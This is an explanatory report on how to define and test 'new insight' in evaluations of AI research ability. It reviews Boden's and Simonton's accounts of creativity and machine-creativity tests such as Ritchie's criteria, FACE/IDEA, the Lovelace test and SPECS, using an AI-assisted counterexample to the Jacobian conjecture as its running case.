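# Criteria for Novel Insight in Evaluations of AI Research Ability

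## What is a new insight, and how is creativity defined?

Evaluations of AI research ability test whether an AI system can do original research. The hardest part of designing one is distinguishing a new insight from a correct result that didn't require one. Psychologists and computer scientists have spent decades defining creativity, so their definitions are the natural place to look for a criterion. The need for a criterion is clearest when people agree on all the facts about a result but disagree about whether to call it a new insight.

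In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Harvard and the AI company Anthropic, announced that the Jacobian conjecture is false. The conjecture, which Fortune (2026) traces to the German mathematician Ott-Heinrich Keller in 1939, is about polynomial maps, rules that use polynomials to turn one list of complex numbers into another. The conjecture, as stated in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) on the blog What's new, is that such a map has a polynomial inverse whenever its Jacobian determinant, which measures how the map stretches volume near a point, is the same non-zero number everywhere. Alpöge used Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to find a map in three variables that meets this condition but has no inverse. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that several mathematicians verified the example independently. The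 day after the announcement, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the example with Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a proof.

The mathematics is settled, but the result can be described as either a discovery or the product of a search. The mathematician Abhishek Saha, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine, thought it was probably the biggest conjecture in which AI had played a significant role, which is how people talk about discoveries. The blogger benn, in *Brute intelligence*, put the same result under the heading "the industrialization of trying stuff", which describes a search. The map was previously unknown and closed an 87-year-old question, but a counterexample can also be found by trying candidates, because checking one is routine: compute the determinant, then exhibit two inputs with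 the same output. Terence Tao's remark that the example "appears like a massive miracle" is consistent with either a stroke of insight or a lucky hit.

The choice affects forecasts of AI progress as well as credit. Capability evaluations test what an AI system can do, and forecasts that AI will speed up AI research depend on its research ability. These forecasts assume a feedback loop in which AI systems help build better systems, which then do AI research even faster. The speed of this loop depends on which parts of the research AI can take over. Suppose that having new ideas takes a tenth of the working time in AI research, and that AI did everything else instantly. Research would then run only ten times as fast, because the remaining tenth would still go at human pace. That limit would disappear if AI could supply the ideas too. Two forecasters who disagree only about whether results like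 Alpöge's contain ideas of the needed kind will therefore predict very different futures. They lack an operational criterion, a rule specifying which observations decide whether a concept such as "new insight" applies.

### Boden's account

Most work on creative machines draws on definitions by Margaret Boden, a British philosopher and cognitive scientist. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, she describes creative ideas as "new, surprising, and valuable". Her shorter definition in *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) requires only novelty and value, and treats surprise as something that certain creative ideas produce. Boden also thinks we should ask how creative an idea is and in what way, rather than whether it is creative. An evaluator who has to report whether a system can do original research may still need a yes-or-no answer.

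Boden distinguishes two senses of "new". An idea is P-creative (P for psychological) if it is new to the person who has it, even if others had it before. It is H-creative (H for historical) if, in addition, nobody has had it before, at least "so far as we know". P-novelty and H-novelty refer to the newness alone, leaving aside value and surprise. Boden imagines a twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* and who compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. She considers the girl imaginative even though Shakespeare said it first. But if an adult had mentioned one or two of the key ideas while talking with the girl, one might withhold the credit. Anyone assessing a theorem that a model proved under a mathematician's guidance similarly has to consider whether the mathematician supplied key ideas.

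Boden cares mostly about P-creativity, because a psychologist wants to know how people have ideas at all. Boden also applies the distinction between P-creativity and H-creativity to older AI work. Some programs rediscovered scientific generalisations that humans had found centuries earlier, which is P-creative at best, while another designed a three-dimensional silicon chip that won a patent. An evaluator of research ability needs both notions, because H-novelty shows that a result adds to what humanity knows, while P-novelty shows that the system can produce such ideas. A rediscovery can demonstrate this ability if the system had no access to the original. That condition is hard to meet with a language model, since its training text may contain the idea in some form.

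Boden distinguishes three kinds of surprise and pairs each with a type of creativity. An idea can surprise because it is unlikely, like a 100-to-1 outsider winning the Derby. This is the surprise of combinational creativity, which joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump or Bohr and Rutherford pictured the atom as a solar system. An idea can also surprise because it turns out to belong to a way of thinking one already had. The matching type is exploratory creativity, which moves through a "conceptual space", a structured style of thought whose rules generate its possible members. Examples include a chemist working out a molecule that accepted theory allows but nobody had thought of, and a mathematician extending a known theorem by the field's known methods.

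The deepest surprise is astonishment at an idea that seemed impossible. It accompanies transformational creativity, in which someone changes or drops a rule of the conceptual space. Boden's example is benzene. Chemists had assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms, which ruled out a ring. August Kekulé proposed that benzene's carbon atoms form a ring, and this led to aromatic chemistry.

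The Jacobian counterexample does not fit Boden's pairing of kinds of surprise with kinds of creativity. The map obeys every existing rule for polynomial maps, so finding it was exploration. But anyone who believed the conjecture thought such a map was impossible, so its discovery caused the astonishment that Boden associates with transformation. Judges will therefore classify the discovery differently depending on whether they go by the kind of surprise or by whether a rule changed.

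Boden also concedes that there is no clear line between exploring a space and transforming it, because any change of rule, however trivial, allows structures that were impossible before. Someone has to judge whether a given change is superficial or fundamental. A more radical objection is that transformation is merely exploration one level up. She replies that only transformation changes the initial rules of the space. This reply works when the rules are written down, as in a computer program, but the rules of a research field are, by her own account, largely or wholly implicit, and two experts can reconstruct them differently.

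### The standard definition and the four perspectives

Most psychologists use a simpler definition of creativity. Runco and Jaeger's *The Standard Definition of Creativity* (2012) requires originality and effectiveness, and Kim and Runco's *Quantifying the Standard Definition of Creativity* (2026) restates the definition in the same two terms. Effectiveness is also called usefulness, value or fit, among other names. This report uses "utility" for all of them.

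*Analyzing Ambiguity in the Standard Definition of Creativity* faults the standard definition, which requires an idea to be original and effective, for leaving out the possible role of a subjective judge. In *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton (2022) similarly observes that researchers often fail to say whether the creator or a consensus of other people assesses the idea, even though the two may disagree. He thinks physicists may have a fair idea of how colleagues will receive their work, but that psychologists are less likely to, and poets even less so.

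A second gap concerns what the judge should look at. Jordanous, in *Four PPPPerspectives on Computational Creativity*, draws on Rhodes, who collected 40 definitions of creativity and found four subjects among them: the person who creates, the process, the product, and the "press", Rhodes's term for the environment that influences the creator and receives the work. Jordanous applies the scheme to machines, where the "person" may be the program but may also include the people who built it or work with it.

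In Alpöge's case, the product is a map in three variables. The process is whatever Claude Fable 5 did to produce it, and the person is either the model or the model together with Alpöge. The environment includes Akhil Mathew, the Chicago mathematician who suggested the problem, and the people who checked the answer. Separating these elements resolves some of the dispute over "discovery" and "search", since "discovery" describes the product, "search" describes the process, and one result can be both. The remaining disagreement is about whether the process should count.

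Researchers in computational creativity, the field that studies creative behaviour in machines, have argued for years about whether judging creativity requires looking at the process as well as the output. Graeme Ritchie, whose formal tests for creative programs look only at output, held that process is unimportant, arguing that people judge one another's creativity by what they produce and cannot easily observe how they produced it. He later allowed that mechanisms can matter in more theoretical research. Simon Colton replied with the example of two nearly identical paintings of dots, one with the dots placed at random and the other with their positions representing the artist's friendships. He expects buyers to prefer the second. Jordanous reasonably questions whether the example is about creativity or only about appeal. She also reports that some critics accept a program's work as creative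 until they learn how mundane its workings are, which counts against examining the process.

Ritchie's position is fair to AI systems, because nobody inspects a mathematician's brain before crediting a theorem. But a system that copied a proof from its training data would submit the same product as one that worked the proof out, and only the second would have shown research ability. Evaluators must therefore consider at least whether the system already had the answer, even though that is a fact about the process.

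### Simonton's formula

A definition in words also leaves open how to combine its parts. Simonton (2012), in *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, took the requirements that the US Patent Office puts on an invention, which must be new, useful and non-obvious, turned each into a number between 0 and 1, and multiplied them. Simonton (2021), in *Scientific Creativity*, gives the formula for a single scientist at work on a problem:

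*c* = (1 − *p*) × *u* × (1 − *v*)

Here *p* is the probability that the scientist produces the idea at the outset. It is 1 for an answer that comes to mind immediately and 0 for one that does not come in the first session. The idea's originality is 1 − *p*. The utility *u* is how well the finished idea works, for instance the share of requirements it meets. Thomas Edison's lamp filament had to meet several requirements at once, and a candidate could fail on durability alone. The last term, *v*, is how much the scientist knew about that utility beforehand. It is 0 for ignorance, about 0.5 for an educated guess, and 1 for someone who already knew. Simonton calls 1 − *v* "surprise" or "nonobviousness". The second name is better for evaluators, because the quantity concerns knowledge and "surprise" suggests a feeling.

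Because the criteria are multiplied, an idea that lacks any one of them scores zero. If originality and utility were added instead, Simonton points out, someone who reinvented the wheel today would score well for usefulness, and an aeroplane made of cinderblocks would score well for originality.

Without the third ingredient, *v*, a lucky guess can't be distinguished from the routine application of expertise, because in both a likely idea turns out to work. Simonton gives an example from physics. The Michelson–Morley experiment had failed to detect the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. Both the Lorentz–FitzGerald contraction and Einstein's special relativity account for this result with equivalent equations, so Simonton scores them equally on novelty and utility, the two criteria in the standard definition. He still ranks Einstein's contribution as more creative, because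 the contraction hypothesis came from within classical physics and Einstein's principles challenged it.

For example, a researcher tries an unusual construction that she initially had only a one-in-ten chance of producing (*p* = 0.1). It meets most of what the problem demands (*u* = 0.8), and beforehand she gave it one chance in five of working (*v* = 0.2). The score is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.576. A judge who has read the solution then scores the same idea. Because he knows that it works, it seems natural to him, and he puts *v* at 0.9. The score falls to 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.072, an eighth of what it was, although the idea hasn't changed. Psychologists call this hindsight bias.

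Under a strict reading of the formula, the judge has made a mistake. Simonton defines all three terms by the scientist's own experience while solving the problem and explicitly excludes later assessments such as peer review and citations. In practice, though, usually only outside judges are available, and they make their assessments afterwards. Unless somebody recorded an estimate of *v* before the test, they have to reconstruct it already knowing the answer.

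Even honest reconstruction would leave some disagreement, because *v* differs from person to person. In the 1870s two inventors, Pelton and Hesse, independently designed the same water wheel for Californian gold mines. As Simonton tells the story, Hesse saw it as a fairly obvious extension of an earlier device and did not apply for a patent. Pelton, who had a different starting point and found the design through a lucky accident with splashing water, did apply. The wheels were indistinguishable, but the formula gives Pelton the higher score. *Subjective semantic surprise resulting from divided attention* extends the point from creators to judges, because if surprise is subjective, the circumstances in which someone meets an idea can change how creative it seems. Evaluating an AI result therefore requires choosing whose *v* to use, since the model's, its operator's and the field's may all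 differ. The Patent Office handles this problem by asking what would have been obvious to a person of "ordinary skill in the art", a standard observer who is neither the inventor nor the examiner.

The meaning of *v* is also ambiguous. In 2012 it was the expectation that an idea would prove acceptable; by 2021 it had become knowledge of how useful the idea is. The two readings differ for someone with no opinion, who might give an idea an even chance (*v* = 0.5) while knowing nothing about it (*v* = 0), and the second reading doubles the score. Neither reading handles active disbelief well. Tsao, Ting and Johnson (2019), who define a creative outcome as "implausible utility", use the example of Alfred Wegener's 1912 theory of continental drift, which others at first disbelieved. The sceptics had a view about the theory's utility, but it was wrong. Success against informed opposition seems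 more surprising than success where nobody had a view, but a scale of knowledge that starts at zero for ignorance cannot give disbelief a lower value.

Kim and Runco instead object that a plain product weights its terms equally in every field and lowers middling scores too much. Two ratings of 0.5 multiply to 0.25, and three to 0.125. They propose a weighted geometric mean, which raises each term to a power before multiplying, with the powers adding up to 1. With equal weights, this is the cube root of Simonton's product, so the two scores in the earlier example become roughly 0.83 and 0.42. Taking the cube root doesn't change how ideas rank, but any pass mark would have to change. Unequal weights can change the ranking as well. Evaluators therefore have to set the weights and the pass mark before they can use such a formula to judge ideas.

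*What Shapes a Creative Machine Mind?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark that cites Simonton's definition but averages AI models' scores for usefulness, originality and surprise instead of multiplying them. This makes a large difference to the result. On question answering, the model DeepSeek R1 scored 87.4 out of 100 for usefulness, 5.0 for originality and 6.3 for surprise. These scores average 32.9, but multiplying them as Simonton prescribes gives about 0.3 out of 100. The benchmark also measures surprise differently, using the model's stated confidence in an answer it has already produced, whereas Simonton's *v* is about what the solver knew beforehand.

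### What "insight" adds

None of these definitions mentions insight, which means something more than creativity. In ordinary use, an insight is an understanding of why something is so, not only that it is so. Psychologists use the word for a way of solving problems in which the solver gets stuck, comes to see the problem differently, and then has the answer all at once, often with a feeling of "aha". A classic laboratory case is Norman Maier's two-string problem of 1931. The task is to tie together two strings that hang from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The solution is to fasten a weight to one string and set it swinging. Solvers can't get there gradually by stretching farther, because they have to see the string as a pendulum.

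An evaluator cannot observe the feeling of insight. With people, evaluators rely on reports of the feeling, but a language model that has learned from human writing can produce the same reports whether or not it has the feeling. Evaluators lose little by leaving the feeling out, because it was never good evidence that an idea would succeed. Simonton insists that even inspired ideas need checking afterwards, and that some fail.

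A change in how the solver represents the problem is partly observable. It may appear in working notes or a log of attempts, for example when a model drops one formulation and starts again from another, provided that the written steps reflect what the model actually did. Understanding can be observed too, because someone who understands why a construction works can say which assumptions it needs and adapt it to a neighbouring problem. An examiner can set such tasks for a person or a machine. The terms of Simonton's formula can also be observed. Repeated runs show how often a system comes up with an idea, a forecast made before the test shows how promising the idea looked, and the test shows whether it works. A criterion for new insight that uses only this evidence will leave out the inner experience. That omission seems acceptable, since judges assess published theorems by mathematicians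 they have never met without access to that experience.

### Four tests of stability

A definition gives a criterion its content but does not guarantee that people can rely on its verdicts. That reliability is called "stability" here, and a stable criterion passes four tests. The tests are a working standard adopted for this report, not an established one. Each prevents a common way of changing the verdict without learning anything about the case.

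Evaluators must fix the criterion in advance, including its pass mark and standard observer. Critics and enthusiasts both break this rule if they wait until after the Jacobian result to decide whether counterexamples count.

Judges who work independently from the same record of a case should reach the same verdict. They might disagree on Boden's question of whether a change of rule is superficial or fundamental, or on *v* if each estimates it from his or her own knowledge.

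Tests of creativity must treat humans and machines alike, and some proposals openly do not. Kim and Runco's formula, for example, allows an optional term for intentionality or authenticity, which they set to zero for any work an AI made alone because they hold that algorithms lack creative intent. Since the terms are multiplied, the whole score is then zero, however novel or useful the work. Work that a person directs and an AI merely helps to carry out can still score above zero. One may hold this view of authenticity on philosophical grounds, but a test that includes it cannot show whether machines have new ideas, because the answer is built into it. Demanding a full transcript from a model while taking a mathematician's word for how the idea came would also be unequal treatment, though less obviously so.

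Finally, the verdict must not change unless new facts about the case appear. The discovery of an earlier paper with the same idea can overturn a finding of H-novelty without showing any fault in the criterion. Evidence that a despised idea works can also change the verdict. Ignaz Semmelweis's contemporaries reviled him for saying that doctors could prevent puerperal fever by washing their hands, and a judge who later rated his idea as more useful would be responding to evidence. But the verdict must not change just because a method has become familiar or because machines now produce such results every month, since these are not facts about the case.

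Stability alone does not make a criterion useful. Evaluators could fix the rule "the proof is longer than fifty pages" in advance, apply it identically to people and machines, agree on every verdict, and have no reason to revise one later, but they would learn nothing about insight.

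## How have definitions of creativity been turned into tests for machines?

To turn a definition of creativity into a test, someone must decide what to observe and how much of it is enough. Researchers in computational creativity have proposed several ways to do this for programs, mostly those that make poems, pictures and music. Two mathematical programs, AM and HR, show how the proposals work on something closer to research.

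### Ritchie's criteria

Ritchie (2007), in *Some Empirical Criteria for Attributing Creativity to a Computer Program*, starts from the set of results, *R*, that a program has produced in a finished run. A second set, the "inspiring set" *I*, contains the existing examples that guided the making of the program. These may be works the designer knew, works the program is meant to reproduce, or a database it draws on as it runs.

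Human judges give each result two ratings between 0 and 1. The typicality rating, typ, measures how far the item is an example of the intended kind, such as a joke or a sonnet. The value rating, val, measures how good an example it is. Ritchie does not ask judges to rate novelty directly, because they would compare the item with everything they know, whereas he is interested in P-novelty, which is newness to the program itself. He instead derives novelty from whether a result is untypical of its kind or lies outside the inspiring set.

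Four thresholds turn the ratings into verdicts. A result counts as typical if typ is at least α, untypical if typ is at most β, and good if val is at least γ. The fourth threshold, θ, is the pass mark for each criterion. Ritchie lists 18 criteria, including these (# stands for the number of items in a set):

| Criterion | Condition | What the program has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | average typ over *R* > θ | produce the right kind of thing |
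| 4 | #(good results) ÷ #*R* > θ | produce good things |
| 9 | #(results in *I*) ÷ #*I* > θ | reproduce the examples |
| 10a | 1 − #(results in *I*) ÷ #*R* > θ | produce more than the examples |
| 16 | #(good results outside *I*) ÷ #(results outside *I*) > θ | produce new things that are mostly good |
| 18 | #(good, untypical results outside *I*) ÷ #(results outside *I*) > θ | produce new things that are good and unusual |

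Suppose a program built around three known conjectures prints ten conjectures, two of them copied from those three. Judges rate the value of the eight new ones at 0.9, 0.8, 0.65, 0.65, 0.6, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. An evaluator who sets γ at 0.6 and θ at 0.5 counts six of the eight as good, so the program scores 0.75 on Criterion 16 and passes. If the evaluator sets γ at 0.7 instead, the same ratings make only two of the eight good, so the score drops to 0.25 and the program fails. The criteria can also conflict. The two copies raise the program's score on Criterion 9 from 0 to 0.67 but lower its score on Criterion 10a from 1 to 0.8.

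Results from real programs are also sensitive to the thresholds. WASP, a program by Pablo Gervás that writes four-line stanzas of Spanish verse, had a single sixteenth-century sonnet as its inspiring set. Volunteers rated 168 of its stanzas. Ritchie reports that 24 per cent counted as good with the thresholds at 0.7, half at 0.5, and 68 per cent at 0.3. Gervás suggested that evaluators should perhaps set the thresholds beforehand, to suit the domain or the aims of the system.

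Ritchie suggests deriving thresholds from the ratings that judges give to human work. Haenen and Rauchas had done something like this with a program that writes melodies. Sixteen of its 21 melodies met a threshold near the middle of the scale, but only eight reached the average rating that judges gave to melodies by human composers. Calibrating on human work is better because it puts people and programs on one scale and gives a reason for the threshold. The evaluator still has to choose which human work to use. In mathematics, the average result in a student's thesis would set a very different threshold from the average result in a leading journal.

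On the four tests of stability, Ritchie's scheme fixes the formulas and the kinds of evidence but lets the evaluator choose the criteria, the thresholds, the rating method and the boundaries of the inspiring set. He intended this, since he describes the list as a repertoire to select from and thinks it is too early to standardise one selection. Most people who applied the scheme still used the original version's 14 criteria as a checklist, and some changed what the terms meant. Divago's evaluators, for example, measured the concept-blending program's typicality as closeness to the inspiring set, which made two separate ingredients of the scheme nearly the same. Two teams can therefore both report scores on Ritchie's criteria but measure different things.

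The scheme is much better at treating people and machines equally. In *Assessing Creativity*, Ritchie (2001) objects that Boden sets a higher bar for machines. We infer from people's work that they have transformed a conceptual space, but she also requires a program to have carried out the transformation explicitly. Ritchie adds that building a favoured mechanism into the definition of creativity makes it impossible to discover by experiment which mechanisms produce creative results. Anyone who wants to know whether large-scale search can yield new insights has the same reason to avoid a definition that rules out search.

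The inspiring set is harder to apply to current AI. The designer of a joke generator may be able to list the jokes that guided the work, but the equivalent for a language model includes its training text, which few outsiders can inspect. Ritchie concedes that a wide inspiring set is hard to delimit, and that his criteria detect only exact copies, so a lightly reworded example counts as new. His remedy is to treat everything within some distance *d* of the inspiring set as a copy, which adds another threshold.

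### Skill, appreciation and imagination

Colton, who used two dot paintings to argue for looking at process, would call a program creative only if people perceive skill, appreciation and imagination in its behaviour (*Creativity Versus the Perception of Creativity in Computational Systems*, 2008). He argues that a painter without skill would produce nothing, one without appreciation would produce nothing of value, and one without imagination would at best produce pastiches of other people's work. If all three are present, he would call the program creative however much the programmer or the audience also contributed.

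Colton applied the test to his own program, HR, named after the mathematicians Hardy and Ramanujan. HR starts with a few simple concepts, such as multiplication, and builds new ones with a small set of "production rules". When two concepts have exactly the same examples, HR conjectures that they are equivalent and passes the conjecture to other programs to prove or refute. Colton counts concept-building and proof as skill. HR also has measures of interestingness that determine which concept it builds on next, and he counts these as appreciation.

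Colton's evidence for imagination is a result about refactorable numbers, which are divisible by the number of divisors they have. Nine is refactorable because it has three divisors (1, 3 and 9) and is divisible by three. HR started with only the ability to multiply two numbers and took ten minutes to conjecture that every odd refactorable number is a perfect square. Colton regards the concept of refactorable numbers as P-creative and believes the conjecture was H-creative. He says we would be inclined to call a child or an undergraduate imaginative if they had produced the conjecture from the same start.

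That comparison is fair to machines, but Colton provides no scale for judging how much imagination is enough. The conjecture that odd refactorable numbers are perfect squares has a short proof. Divisors come in pairs that multiply to the number, except that the square root of a perfect square pairs with itself, so only squares have an odd number of divisors. A refactorable number is divisible by its number of divisors, so an odd one must have an odd number of divisors and is therefore a square. A judge who has just read this proof may find the conjecture trivial, while one who saw only HR's starting point may be impressed.

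A larger difficulty is that Colton's test concerns how people perceive a program. He reports, on anecdotal evidence, that people value the pictures of his program The Painting Fool more when they can watch it add each stroke than if it produced them rapidly. He also warns programmers that too much information about a program may reinforce the impression that it merely follows instructions. The verdict depends partly on how the program is presented, so two judges who have heard different accounts of it can easily disagree.

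Colton's case for examining process is also weaker in science than in art. A position statement for *Creativity versus the Perception of Creativity in Computational Systems* acknowledges that scientists can often measure the value of a hypothesis objectively without knowing how it arose. Colton found that judging output was more than adequate while he was developing HR.

### Ventura's trivial programs

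In *A Reductio Ad Absurdum Experiment in Sufficiency for Evaluating (Computational) Creative Systems* (2008), the computer scientist Dan Ventura challenged Ritchie's and Colton's combined proposals by asking whether a program could satisfy both without deserving to be called creative. As a thought experiment, he specified two programs and worked out what they would score, but ran neither.

The first, RASTER, is meant to make recognisable black-and-white images of 450 by 350 pixels. It fills in the pixels at random, picks a random picture from the web, reduces it to black and white, and compares the two. If they are close enough, it outputs its own image; otherwise it starts again. Ventura used one rating, recognisability, for both typicality and value, and gave RASTER no inspiring set. These choices made 15 of Ritchie's 18 criteria redundant, undefined or empty. RASTER meets the other three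 because its results have a high average value, nearly all of them are good, and none comes from the inspiring set. Ventura also credits it with Colton's three qualities: imagination in the random search, appreciation in the comparison, and skill in producing only recognisable images.

One objection to RASTER is that it would never finish, because an image of this size has 157,500 pixels and there are therefore 2 to the power of 157,500 possible images, a number with more than 47,000 digits. Ventura therefore designed iRASTER, which generates candidates by applying genetic operators to a set of example images and should finish much sooner. iRASTER meets six of the seven criteria that apply to it, failing only Criterion 9, which requires it to reproduce its examples. Ventura is certain that RASTER is not creative and somewhat less certain that iRASTER is not.

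The experiment exposes a gap in Ritchie's criteria that matters more in research than in art. The criteria can catch a program that copies what it was built from, but not one that arrives by another route at something that already exists. Ventura calculates the scores for the limiting case in which the permitted difference shrinks to zero and every image RASTER outputs is a black-and-white copy of a picture already on the web. RASTER still gets full marks for avoiding replication, because the web pictures do not guide its search and so, he argues, are not part of its inspiring set.

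Ventura suggests two repairs. The first is to require a program to satisfy a good share of all the criteria, which would count against RASTER because it satisfies only three of the 18. But Ritchie's rules allow criteria to be dropped without penalty, so a defender could report that RASTER satisfies three out of three. The second is to measure efficiency, for instance by dividing the number of finished works by the total number of finished and discarded works. This would quantify the complaint that a discovery came from merely trying things, but it would also penalise a mathematician who fills a notebook with failed attempts before one works.

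### FACE, IDEA and the comparison of AM with HR

Colton also worked with Charnley and Pease on a more formal description of process. Their paper, *Computational Creativity Theory*, presents two models. FACE describes what a program does, and IDEA describes the effect it has.

FACE is named after four things a program can produce. A concept (C) is something executable that turns inputs into outputs, and an expression (E) is one input to a concept together with its output. An aesthetic measure (A) is a function that scores concepts and expressions. Framing information (F) is text that explains or justifies the rest. For each of the four, a program can produce the thing itself (superscript *g*) or a method for producing such things (superscript *p*), which makes eight kinds of act. A program that invents the concept of a refactorable number and gives 9 as an example has performed ⟨Cᵍ, Eᵍ⟩. If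 it also invents the measure it uses to judge the concept interesting, it has performed ⟨Aᵍ, Cᵍ, Eᵍ⟩. A bar over a letter shows that a person supplied that part. This notation is useful for assessing autonomy because the evaluator has to state who contributed what.

Even multiplying two numbers counts as a creative act, ⟨E*ᵍ*⟩, so the model is useful mainly for comparing programs. Colton and colleagues demonstrate it on HR and its predecessor AM, which Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1970s to explore set theory and number theory. Both programs invent concepts, find examples and rank them by measures that people supplied. The two are equally creative when compared by the kinds of act they perform. HR is more creative when compared by process, because it also proves and disproves conjectures, while AM ranks higher by the share of its output that is interesting.

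Colton and colleagues discount AM's advantage because AM had more production rules than it formed concepts in any session, which suggests that Lenat had tuned it to reach particular results. HR, by contrast, produced thousands of concepts from a handful of rules. This is a good point, but Colton created HR and raised the point after seeing a ranking that put HR second. Although FACE's notation is precise, the model does not specify beforehand which comparison should decide, so it fails the requirement to fix the criterion in advance.

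A better way to check for tuning, which Colton, Pease and Ritchie proposed in 2001, is to remove a piece of a program's knowledge, run the program again and see which valuable results disappear. If the lost results include reinventions of known examples but nothing new, that knowledge was fine-tuned. Anyone with access to the program can repeat the test, and the outcome doesn't depend on whose program it is.

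IDEA stands for the iterative cycle of development, execution and appreciation in which people build software and show it to an audience. Each member of an ideal audience rates a creative act from −1 (strong dislike) to +1 (strong liking) and rates the effort they would spend on understanding it from 0 to 1. Averaging these ratings gives measures such as popularity and provocation. The model measures impact instead of value, which suits art better than mathematics. If half the audience rates a proof −1 and the other half rates it +1, the proof scores 0.5 for popularity and the maximum of 1 for divisiveness, whether or not it is correct.

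The more useful part of IDEA for research is a set of stages based on distance from existing knowledge. In the re-invention stage, a program produces things that are close to what the world knows but that its programmer did not supply. To reach the discovery stage, it must produce at least one thing that is farther than a lower limit from everything known, yet close enough to something known for people to assess it. Past an upper limit, people need a new context to judge the work. Colton and colleagues conclude that HR, which has contributed to the literature on number theory and algebra, reached the discovery stage and that AM never did. They report no distances and set neither limit, so this conclusion is expert opinion expressed in the model's terms. They also apply both models only to software and don't claim to describe human behaviour, so judging people and software by the same standard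 remains untested.

Ritchie's criteria give a more favorable view of AM. He notes that showing a computer could reach many interesting known concepts from simple beginnings would have been a useful finding even if AM had produced nothing original. Criterion 9 captures that achievement. But Criterion 18, which rewards good and unusual new work, is awkward to apply to mathematics. Everything HR outputs is a well-formed conjecture, so if typicality means being a genuine conjecture, every result has a typicality of 1 and HR scores zero. Judges would instead have to rate how closely a conjecture resembles the usual ones, and experts may well disagree about that.

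### Tests based on imitation and surprise

A simpler idea is to adapt the Turing test, in which an interrogator questions a computer and a person and tries to tell which is which. Versions that test creativity usually drop the questioning. In one, listeners hear pieces of music and guess which ones a machine composed. In Boden's version for art, a program passes if people cannot distinguish its work from a human's "and/or" if they see as much aesthetic value in it as in a human's.

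Pease and Colton, in *On impact and evaluation in Computational Creativity*, argue that imitation is the wrong standard for originality. People can often recognise work by a child or by an artist from another culture, and this does not make it less creative, so a recognisably mechanical style should not count against a program. An imitation test also rewards pastiche and superficial tricks, such as adding random wobbles to lines so that they look hand-drawn. They add that a fair version would need real interaction, with requests such as "draw something warm" or questions about why a picture is good, and that in 2011 no program came close to passing one. Language models can now respond to such requests, so this last objection is much weaker. The first two objections apply fully to mathematics, where a copied proof would pass.

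Their remaining argument is that the test hides information needed to judge creativity. They cite a poetry reviewer who would find a poem about childbirth mediocre if a mother had written it and insightful if a man had. If the goal is stable ratings, this example supports hiding the author. A judge who rates the same poem differently for a mother and a man is likely to do the same for a mathematician and a machine. The evaluator does need to know what the author had read beforehand, but can give the judge that information without revealing who or what the author is.

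Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, also complain that the Turing test encourages trickery. They named their alternative after Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a planned mechanical computer, had no pretensions to originate anything. According to Riedl (2014), in *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, a program passes their test if it produces an output through a repeatable process, not a hardware fluke, and neither its designer nor someone with the designer's knowledge and resources can explain how it did so.

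Riedl reports the objection that no program can pass, because anyone able to build the system could explain its output given enough time. Even with a learning system, the designer could work out what data the output required. The result depends largely on what counts as an explanation. Every neural network fails if a general account of the training method and data is enough, but many dull outputs pass if the designer has to trace how the network arrived at that particular output. Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020), an article about Bringsjord's test, warns that surprising results are not the same as creativity.

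The Lovelace test is very different from a test of discovery. HR would fail it because Colton could trace the conjecture about refactorable numbers through HR's production rules, even if the conjecture was new to mathematics. The verdict can also change when researchers develop better tools for explaining neural networks, although the output and its place in mathematics stay the same. The test also cannot be applied to human mathematicians, because they have no designer.

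Riedl's replacement test does not involve explanation. A human evaluator chooses a type of work and a set of constraints, such as a story in which aliens abduct a boy and a girl saves the world with the help of a talking cat. A referee vetoes requests that would be unrealistic for an average person. The evaluator then decides whether the program's work meets the constraints, without rating its beauty, and adds one constraint per round until the program fails. The program's score is the average, across many evaluators, of the round in which it fails.

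Riedl's test is one of the more stable designs, because evaluators set the constraints before seeing the work and could give the same task to a person. Judges should also agree more often on whether a story contains a talking cat than on whether it is imaginative. But Riedl sets no passing score and aims at the level of an unskilled amateur. The evaluator also supplies much of the originality, because the request already contains the odd combination of ideas. A research version would have to specify what a solution must achieve without giving away the idea needed to achieve it.

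### SPECS

Each of these schemes has its own definition of creativity. *A Standardised Procedure for Evaluating Creative Systems* (Jordanous, 2012) standardises the procedure but lets the evaluator choose the definition. In this procedure, called SPECS, the evaluator states what it means for the system to be creative, derives standards from that statement, and tests the system against each standard.

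Jordanous extracted a definition of creativity from the academic literature on human and computational creativity, for evaluators without one of their own. She assumed that if writers use a word significantly more often than expected when discussing a topic, the word is connected to the topic's meaning. She used the log-likelihood ratio to find 694 such words, then grouped them into 14 components of creativity through a mixture of automatic clustering and inspection. This method is less arbitrary than one researcher's intuition, but word frequency shows what scholars discuss, which is not necessarily what creativity requires. A word may be common because researchers disagree about whether it belongs in the definition.

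Jordanous tried SPECS on four programs that improvise music, and GenJam came out as the most creative. She then compared the results with those from surveys of human opinion, Ritchie's criteria and Colton's three qualities. The overall verdicts were fairly consistent, and SPECS produced the most feedback on each program's strengths and weaknesses. People found it difficult to judge creativity without being given a definition, and found SPECS easier. The consistency is encouraging, but four programs of one kind are a small sample, and methods that produce the same ranking may still give different results on whether any of the programs passes.

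SPECS meets the first test of stability if the evaluator writes down the definition and standards before seeing the results, but it doesn't guarantee that the other tests are met. If one evaluator includes intention in the definition and another leaves it out, they will reach different verdicts on the same theorem, though the procedure makes the source of their disagreement visible. SPECS also permits a useless definition, so evaluators need some way to judge the evaluation itself.

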